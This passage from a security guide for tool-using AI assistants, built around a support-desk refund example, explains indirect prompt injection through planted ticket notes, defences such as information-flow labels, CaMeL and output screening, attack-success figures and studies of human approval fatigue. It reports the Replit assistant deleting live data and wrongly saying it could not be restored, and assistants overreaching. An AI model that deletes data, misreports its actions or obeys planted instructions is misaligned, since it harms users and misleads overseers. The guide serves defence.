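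The assistant then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). The assistant also said that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, but this is weak evidence of the cause because the same model generated the explanation.

Despite a coding assistant's wider access, the same measures can limit damage at a support desk:

| Measure | At the support desk | In the Replit deletion |
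|---|---|---|
| Separate test data | Developers try new functions on invented customers | Would have kept the live records out of reach |
| Preview | The screen shows "Pay $85.50 to Northwind Traders" before the payment | Could have shown how many records would disappear |
| Draft | `send_message` saves an email for the manager to send | Could have left the command for Lemkin to run |
| Soft deletion | A deleted ticket stays recoverable for 30 days | Would have helped only if the assistant could not erase records directly |
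| Undo | A refund waits an hour, during which the manager can cancel it | A restore recovered the data |
| Idempotency key | Retrying a refund doesn't pay twice | No help, because one deletion was enough |
| Quota | The assistant can attempt three refunds a day | Would have needed to limit records, since one command can delete many |
| Stop switch | An administrator halts all payments | Probably too late |

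Separate databases would have mattered most, because they protect the live data whatever the assistant does. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic database separation, better restore functions and a mode in which the assistant can only plan and chat. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a real freeze. To enforce one, the platform would have to withdraw the assistant's write permission.

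Undo works best when people can find it without asking the assistant. It also has to suit the system. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that save an application's files and database contents together, which suits one developer. At a support desk, restoring the whole database to an earlier state would erase everything other staff had done since, so the platform needs to reverse individual changes. A sent email or a completed payment may be impossible to reverse, which is the reason for saving emails as drafts and delaying refunds.

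An *idempotency key* is a unique code that identifies one intended action. The host application creates the key when it accepts a refund and sends it with every attempt. The payment system stores the key with the first result. If the same key arrives again after a timeout, the payment system returns the stored result without making another payment. The model should not write the key, because it might write a different one when retrying. If the model makes a separate call to `issue_refund`, the host application would normally give it a new key, so the limit per order is still necessary.

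A *stop switch* is a setting that the host application checks before each call. Using it should also cancel delayed payments and revoke the credential, in case some calls bypass that check. Separate switches for reads and changes would let the manager keep asking questions while payments are off.

Whether a call needs approval can also depend on whether its effects can be reversed. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, notifying an operator of medium-risk ones, and holding high-risk or irreversible ones until a person approves them. An $85.50 refund that the manager can cancel for an hour might therefore run without approval, while an immediate one would have to wait. AWS also recommends a time limit for held calls, after which the system asks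 a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, which for a refund is not to pay.

### A permitted call that the user didn't mean

Suppose the manager writes "Sort out the double charge at Northwind" with order 8841 open, and the assistant refunds $85.50. The amount is below the limit, the order is open, it is the first refund of the day, and a plan for this request would probably include `issue_refund`. But the manager wanted the assistant to find out whether the bank had already reversed the charge, and no rule could detect that intention from the call.

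Questions can also be ambiguous. "How much did we refund to Northwind in October?" could mean refunds paid in October or refunds on orders placed in October. `list_refunds` uses the payment date, so if the manager meant the order date, the assistant can make a permitted call, add the amounts correctly and still answer the wrong question. The host application can at least use the dates in the call to print "Refunds paid from 1 to 31 October 2025" above the total, so that the manager can see which question the assistant answered.

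## What if the data the assistant reads contains instructions?

The assistant may follow those instructions, which is the indirect prompt injection introduced earlier. Suppose somebody at Northwind writes a ticket that asks the assistant for another customer's refund records. The platform copies the ticket into the `customer_note` field. When the manager later asks why Northwind received refunds in October, `list_refunds` returns the note along with the amounts. The model then looks up the other customer and emails the records to Northwind with `send_message`. Every call passes the permission check because the manager is allowed to read those records and write to Northwind. The assistant has become a confused deputy, using the manager's permissions on behalf of the person who wrote the ticket.

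### Why the model can't reliably tell data from instructions

The host application marks the manager's question as a user's message and the refund list as a function's result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the application then joins the whole conversation into one string of text for the model to read. The marks are only part of that string. Training makes a model more likely to obey the user than a function's result, but the model can still obey the result.

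A ticket can contain an instruction without being an attack. For example, "Please cancel the second delivery" is an instruction that the assistant should report to the manager. An attack differs from an ordinary request because its writer has no authority to direct the assistant, and the model can't determine that from the text alone.

Developers have tried marking off untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Shavit used, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted its attacks to each defence, and more than 95% succeeded. Newer models resist attacks better, but not completely. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it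 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget tested. A customer who never sees how the assistant reacted would find it harder to adapt an attack this way.

### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Removing any one of the three capabilities in Willison's rule, mentioned earlier, prevents the theft of private data, but each removal costs something:

| Capability removed | What the assistant can still do | What it can no longer do |
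|---|---|---|
| Private data | Sort tickets and draft general replies | Answer questions about refunds |
| Untrusted text | Total a customer's refunds | Explain why the customer asked for them |
| Ways to send data out | Read tickets and answer the manager | Reply to customers |

For the question about October's total, the host application can make the second removal without affecting the answer, by dropping `customer_note` from the result. The third removal is harder than it looks, because data can leave through a link in the assistant's answer if the manager clicks it, as well as through the web-page function in Shavit's test.

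Even if the assistant cannot send data out, planted text could still lead it to pay a refund or give the manager a false answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes the broader principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

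A platform can also withdraw a capability partway through a session, but the timing matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an assistant with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys planted text, and counts only the leaks that the second one doesn't have. Applied to the support desk, three of his examples differ only in when the host application withdraws `send_message`:

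| Order of steps | What planted text could still send out |
|---|---|
| Read the ticket, read the refunds, withdraw `send_message` | The refunds and anything private already in the session |
| Read the ticket, withdraw `send_message`, read the refunds | Anything private already in the session |
| Withdraw `send_message`, read the ticket, read the refunds | Nothing |

Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that the last order is safe if the host application withdraws every function that planted text could trigger and never restores any of them. The proof assumes that each planted instruction produces a single call and that the attacker can't learn anything from the timing of messages. It also covers only assistants that settle their plan before reading untrusted text, so it doesn't apply to the support desk's ordinary loop, in which the model chooses calls one at a time.

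The drawback is that the assistant can't answer a ticket after reading it. Letting the manager approve a message makes this possible again, but the approval has to cover the exact text. Dongol shows that if the approval covers whatever message comes next, a planted instruction can make the assistant send a different message first, which uses up the approval.

### Screening results before the model reads them

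A screen checks a function's result for planted instructions. In Claude Code, Anthropic runs a detector over files, web pages and other results. If something looks like an attempt to redirect the assistant, the detector adds a warning that the model should treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. Other screens delete or rewrite the suspicious text. On a support desk, deletion could also remove a customer's genuine request, because that request is an instruction too.

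Screening needs few changes to the platform and leaves the assistant able to read, reply and pay. But it offers no guarantee, because it works only if the detector recognises the attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker now has to get past two models, which is harder but not impossible. Anthropic also uses a second model to check the resulting action. Its account gives no separate figures for attacks the detector missed, harmless results it flagged or tasks that failed because of its warnings.

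A platform can also screen what the assistant sends out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an attacker that changed its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked each response before delivery let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The secrets in that test were in the model's instructions, and code can search for a known secret. Refund data is harder to catch, since the model could round the amounts or describe them in words.

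### Labelling data by origin

Information-flow control doesn't try to recognise an attack. It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, then blocks calls that would break a rule about those labels. The labels at the support desk might be:

| Data | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Northwind's refund amounts | Trusted | Support staff and Northwind |
| Northwind's notes | Untrusted | Support staff and Northwind |
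| Northwind's internal credit rating | Trusted | Support staff |

When the model combines data, the result takes the stricter label in each column. A summary of all three rows would be untrusted, and only support staff could read it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft describe two basic rules. The first allows a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it, and the second allows a message only if every recipient may read all of its contents. The email in the attack on the manager's session breaks both rules. The model wrote it after reading the untrusted note, and Northwind is not allowed to read another customer's refunds.

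Under the first rule, everything the model writes after reading one customer's note counts as untrusted, so the assistant can't pay a refund for the rest of the session. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted fields. The model sees a placeholder for the note and can pass that placeholder to a function, and the host application fills in the text. The model can also open the placeholder, but the restriction then applies to its later calls.

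They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates here are averages over four simulated settings without attacks:

| Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks in a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 152 |
| Labels and rules | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, with labels, rules and hidden fields | 50% | 0 |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. The counts of zero also depend on good labels, and the researchers had marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A real platform would have to identify those fields itself. FIDES's lead over plain labelling also varied with the model, growing from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

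Even with correct labels, the guarantee covers only data that passes directly into a message. If the assistant emails Northwind only when a private credit rating is low, the email's arrival reveals something about the rating, whatever the email contains.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, who also work mostly at Microsoft, argue that comparisons like the one above exaggerate the cost. The undefended assistant completes its tasks without stopping, whereas many real products ask a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks each design completed without any approval, and how many approvals the completed tasks needed in total. These are the results with the model o3-mini:

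| Design | Completed without approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels, with approval when a call breaks a rule | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, with approval when a call breaks a rule | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, their extension of FIDES | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia gives the model the rules so that it can plan with them in mind. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text once. If a ticket lists ten changes to make, the manager can read it and declare it trustworthy instead of approving ten calls. Security then depends on her noticing any planted text in it. Kolluri and colleagues note that labels don't prevent a model's own mistakes, and their figures assume that people approve the right actions.

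### Planning the calls first

If the model plans its calls before it reads the data, instructions planted in the data can't add calls to the plan. Shavit's intent graph is based on this idea. In the strictest version Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a customer-service chatbot picks from a few fixed actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never sees what the action returns.

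CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, has the model write its plan as a short program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes the program, and ordinary software runs it. When the program has to interpret untrusted text, it passes the text to a second model that has no access to functions. A plan for "Tell Northwind its October refund total and the main reason" might look like this:

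```python
customer = find_customer("Northwind")
refunds = list_refunds(customer.id, "2025-10-01", "2025-10-31")
total = add_amounts(refunds)
reason = ask_second_model("What is the main reason?", refunds.notes)
send_message(customer.id, f"Total: {total}. Main reason: {reason}")
```

A planted note can change `reason`, because the second model reads it. It can't add a call to `issue_refund` or look up another customer, since neither step is in the program. CaMeL also tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, a policy written in code checks those tags, much as FIDES does. But if the policy allows text from a customer's notes in a message to that customer, Northwind could still receive a false reason.

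The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy and the policies and tags are correct. Some requests are also hard to plan in advance. An assistant asked to "deal with Northwind's latest ticket" can't know which functions it will need until it has read the ticket. The program can include branches for foreseeable cases, and the ticket can influence which one runs, but it can't add a new one. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks and found that the right calls depended on the data in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks and about 43% of banking and workplace-chat tasks.

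Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues write that defences of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, reduce task completion by up to 30%. A support desk would therefore have to measure the loss on its own requests.

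Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. The check could reject a program that issues a refund without first requesting approval, and return the reason so that the model can write a better one. It simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe programs.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one assistant passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three assistants, each running CaMeL without additional data policies. One read job applications from a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address. The first two assistants handled the planted text as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third assistant. The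 third assistant treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to the outside address.

Their remedy sends the request and the data through separate channels, so the next assistant's planning model never sees the data. On their benchmark of cooperating assistants, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each assistant and 0.0% with the separate channels. The remedy reduced task completion, but only modestly for the strongest models. A support desk would face the same problem if one assistant summarised tickets and another wrote the replies.

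### Returning only validated fields

A separate model can also read untrusted text on its own and return an answer in a fixed form. Suppose the manager asks which of last month's complaints concern damaged deliveries. The host application gives each complaint to a fresh copy of the model that has no functions and no other data. The copy returns something like this:

```json
{ "damaged_delivery": true, "order_id": "8841" }
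```

Code checks that the first field is true or false and that the order belongs to the customer who complained, then counts the results. A planted instruction can make the copy misclassify its own complaint, but it can't affect the others or reach the main assistant. The customer could have achieved the same result by falsely reporting a damaged delivery.

The protection depends on how much a field can hold. Adding a free-text `summary` would let planted instructions reach the main assistant. FIDES can record a field's capacity in its labels, so that a rule accepts a true-or-false answer from an untrusted source but rejects a sentence. Even a true-or-false answer is risky if `true` automatically triggers a refund, because an attacker who controls that answer can steal money.

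Costa and colleagues describe such restricted answers but left them out of their main test, so their results don't measure how validated fields affect task completion. The nearest comparison is between FIDES, which could question a separate model in free text and open hidden fields, and a design that hid untrusted data completely. With the rules switched on, FIDES finished 50% of tasks and the other design finished 46%. Validated fields are best suited to sorting and counting, and less suited to questions such as "What are customers unhappy about?", because the developer has to anticipate the possible answers.

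### A commercial test of coding assistants

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. The results appear in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. A successful attack would have led to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, an automated check judges actions in place of the user:

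| Models | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review was associated with about two-thirds fewer successful attacks.

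Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model outside the reported results, and did not adapt them to the systems in the table. Zero successes in 720 attempts therefore doesn't show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who studies it. Repeating each scenario ten times also provides less evidence than testing 720 different ones.

Both products used a generic browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results could be different with the newer version of Auto-review, which OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published them. The rates may also be different at a support desk, where the assistant constantly reads customers' text but usually can't browse the web or run commands.

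Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a method of bypassing auto mode that Rehberger claimed worked 80% of the time. Willison later agreed, however, that the method was not a classic prompt injection. He prefers to run assistants without access to data or functions that could cause harm if an attack succeeded.

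## Do people catch bad actions when asked to approve them?

People often approve bad actions, and they catch fewer as the prompts accumulate. In an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Platforms use approval prompts for decisions that code can't make, such as whether the manager wanted a refund at all. How well a prompt works depends on how often it appears and what it shows.

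### What a reviewer needs to know

The overeager assistant described earlier read the note "Charged twice" while totalling October's refunds and tried to pay Northwind again. If it calls `issue_refund` for $85.50 on order 8841, the policy check holds the payment because nobody has opened that order, and the host application asks the manager to approve it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reviewer needs to know what the user allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. In this case, a prompt that reads "Allow issue_refund?" would not show the manager that she had asked only for a total, that the call would pay out $85.50, or that Northwind had already received $85.50 for the double charge on 29 October. The new payment would compensate Northwind twice.

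The effect of earlier steps is the hardest to see because the call may not show it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. Later, the assistant asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The function is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the assistant made the file can tell that the user prohibited sending it.

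### One dangerous command among many safe ones

People also pay less attention to a prompt after seeing many like it, which psychologists call habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises older research, which found that Android users paid little attention to permission requests and that responses to browser warnings depended on how the warnings looked.

Anthropic published its trial in August 2026. A research vendor recruited professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's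 automated check.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Even a person who reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed would have stopped just six. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation may explain this decline, but it may also be that people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

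The 13.6% figure may not hold for developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful, but knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published no matching test of how often people or auto mode wrongly refused safe commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The figure is even less certain to hold for a support desk, where staff may find it easier to judge a payment to a customer than a shell command.

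In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most permission prompts are probably for safe commands, so even careful users might approve nearly that many. The 39% suggests that users read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, because many of them may reject a plan when they want the work done differently.

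Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded them for serious harmful actions the user had not explicitly requested. It found such actions in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People may have used the two modes for different work, which could explain part of the gap.

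### What developers say about their own approvals

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding assistants (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the assistant's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

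Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and for how long people had used assistants.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky kinds of action without close review. Diffs may help by giving developers something concrete to check, or careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

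Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| What they said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check more carefully if the request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
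| Check more carefully if the request is unexpected | 63.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Others mentioned deadlines. In both surveys, volunteers described their own behaviour, so the results probably understate how often people approve requests without reading them.

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This preference is less safe at a support desk, where a lookup can expose another customer's records. They were more cautious with sensitive data, though, and 61.7% said they would never let an assistant access it.

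### When users write the rules themselves

A platform could prompt users less often by letting them set rules in advance. Yan tested this in the simulated day mentioned earlier, with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. The assistant took 18 actions. The participants' tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

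The first group had to approve or refuse each action. In the second group, a model let eight required actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants for approval. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

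People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 39.6% for those who wrote rules. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The third group also blocked less than the second, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Of the 140 rules, 114 said "ask", which postpones the decision until a prompt appears. When the prompts appeared, people who had written rules approved more overreach than the other groups did:

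| Share of prompts approved | Asked about every action | Model chose when to ask | Users wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 of travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven cases of overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

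Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the third group, people approved 133 at a prompt and "allow" rules let through the other 15. If this group had approved prompts at the same rate as the first, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the first group did. The protection therefore failed mainly at the prompts, which the "ask" rules relied on. Yan's data don't show why these participants approved more. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases.

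Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so the firmer rule, "never", would have blocked them without stopping any required work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was understandable, because participants had to decide without knowing what the assistant would later request.

The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing the rules. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system protects them.

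The participants had no money or messages of their own at stake, and some may have welcomed the call to the airport, so an approval was not always a mistake. Yan's first group caught a much larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers. Yan's study had only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language. But the people and the bad actions also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

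### How much better information helps

Prompts in coding tools often show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of assistants damaging files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows any code in that script to run. A manager who sees only "order 8841" in a support-desk prompt can't tell who will get the money.

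Hossain and colleagues tested how much more information an approval prompt should show. They gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four prompt designs. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, for a total of 960 decisions.

The fullest design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the reviewer the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action about to run, and the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. For example, it might show that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind that description. The proposed system uses software to trace which files came from which data, without relying on the assistant's account of what it did.

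| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised as a Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and showing just the exact arguments helped noticeably. The benefit of organising that information is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions with the Ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either design.

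These results probably overstate how well all four designs would work in practice. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave participants a reason to stay alert, whereas a support manager might see one bad refund among hundreds. The Ledger's statements were also all correct, but Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers could place too much trust in a confident but wrong summary, and they call for a study of that risk.

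Careful review also takes time, about 55 minutes a day for 100 approvals at the Ledger's median of 33.2 seconds each. The software behind the Ledger can instead block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with one assistant, this reduced the share of hostile runs in which an unsafe action took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. The assistant completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, compared with 104 without blocking. So when code can recognise a violation, blocking it will probably protect a platform better than asking a person.

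### Checking an answer

When the assistant only answers a question, there is no payment or message to approve, so the manager has to judge the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people in each, of how people judge answers from an assistant that operates a web browser.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result, even though participants could inspect the assistant's steps and correct its plan. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the assistant had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

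Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the assistant was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the assistant's process had seemed reasonable. The study had few participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

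*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people overseeing assistants. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

At the support desk, a list of the assistant's calls can therefore reassure the manager without helping her spot an error. If `list_refunds` returned only the first page, every call in the list would still look reasonable. She needs information that could reveal the missing refunds, such as "2 of 3 refunds included" beside the total.

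### Fewer prompts, in the right places

Because each prompt makes people less attentive to the next, a platform should reserve prompts for actions that have serious consequences and that code can't evaluate. Most lookups need no prompt, since permissions and row-level filtering can limit them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether somebody can reverse the action and how. A small refund that the manager can cancel within an hour may not need a prompt. For such reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

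Some products already vary the check according to the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an assistant that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs.

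For long tasks, a platform also has to decide when to ask. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed in *When Should Users Check?* that people who found a mistake at the end of a task usually searched the history from the beginning, corrected the faulty step and had the assistant redo the rest. Their model therefore schedules checks by comparing the time a check takes with the time a late discovery would waste. In a test with 48 people, checks placed by the model reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The test did not measure whether people caught harmful actions more often.

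A platform can also ask people to review a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes some coding assistants that do this. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to refund every customer whose delivery arrived damaged in October, and there are twelve of them. Twelve separate prompts would encourage her to click through quickly. One screen could instead list all twelve customers, their orders, the amounts and the total. After she approves the list, the host application would run only those payments, and a changed amount or a thirteenth customer would need a new approval. A plan that says only "refund affected customers" would not give her enough to check.

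However, people who approve plans don't necessarily judge them well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which involving users in planning did not help them trust the assistant to the right degree. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is encouraging, but nobody has shown that people catch more of the dangerous steps when they review plans.

Salerno and colleagues warn that users may keep approving actions because they are tired or facing a deadline, so the platform should not treat ten approved refunds as permission for an eleventh. Yan suggests that the system could respond to repeated approvals by proposing a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

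A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding assistant, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

### A better prompt for `issue_refund`

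For the $85.50 payment to Northwind, a minimal prompt might look like this:

```text
The assistant wants to run issue_refund.

[Allow]   [Deny]
```

A better one would give the manager the facts she needs to refuse it:

```text
Pay $85.50 to Northwind Traders?

You asked:          "How much did we refund to Northwind in October?"
This will pay:      $85.50 to Northwind Traders (C-1042) for order 8841
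Already refunded:   $85.50 for order 8841 on 29 October
Reason for asking:  Nobody has opened order 8841 in this session
Can you undo it?    Yes, for one hour after you approve it

[Pay $85.50]   [Change amount]   [Don't pay this]   [No refunds in this session]
```

The first line after the heading shows that she asked a question and did not request a payment. The third shows that Northwind has already been paid. The host application writes every line from the stored request, the call's arguments and the payment records. It should not use the model's explanation, because the model may have misunderstood the request or followed planted text. The prompt also omits the customer's note, since a customer could use it to persuade the manager directly.

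*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people deceived through an assistant, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. For example, a second refund of the same amount on the same order is probably a duplicate, so the host application could keep the "Pay" button inactive until the manager opens the earlier refund, which would take one click. If every refund required this step, it would become another habit.

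As in Agenra, her approval covers one exact call and works once. The host application stores the customer, order and amount with the approval and compares them with the call immediately before paying. The approval also expires if somebody else refunds the order in the meantime, because the line about earlier refunds would then be out of date. If she chooses "No refunds in this session", the host application stops offering the model `issue_refund` and rejects any further call to that function.

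None of the studies tested this exact prompt, so a platform would need to check whether it works with its own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also describes mixing in deliberately incorrect proposals, which software blocks even if a reviewer approves them. If managers keep approving planted duplicate refunds within two seconds, the assistant is in practice paying refunds unsupervised.

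## Can another model review the calls instead?

A second model can stop many dangerous calls without interrupting anyone, but it often fails when the user's request is ambiguous. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which let through 5.7% to 81% of bad calls in published tests.

Nearly all the evidence comes from coding assistants, whose shell commands can do almost anything on a computer. A support desk's calls are easier to read because each one is just a function name and a few arguments. But telling whether the manager agreed to a refund is as hard as telling whether a developer agreed to a deletion.

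### How auto mode reaches a decision

The design that Anthropic described in March 2026 applies fixed rules before the reviewer sees a call. Functions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because developers can inspect and reverse them later. Users can add rules that allow particular commands, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because it would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer.

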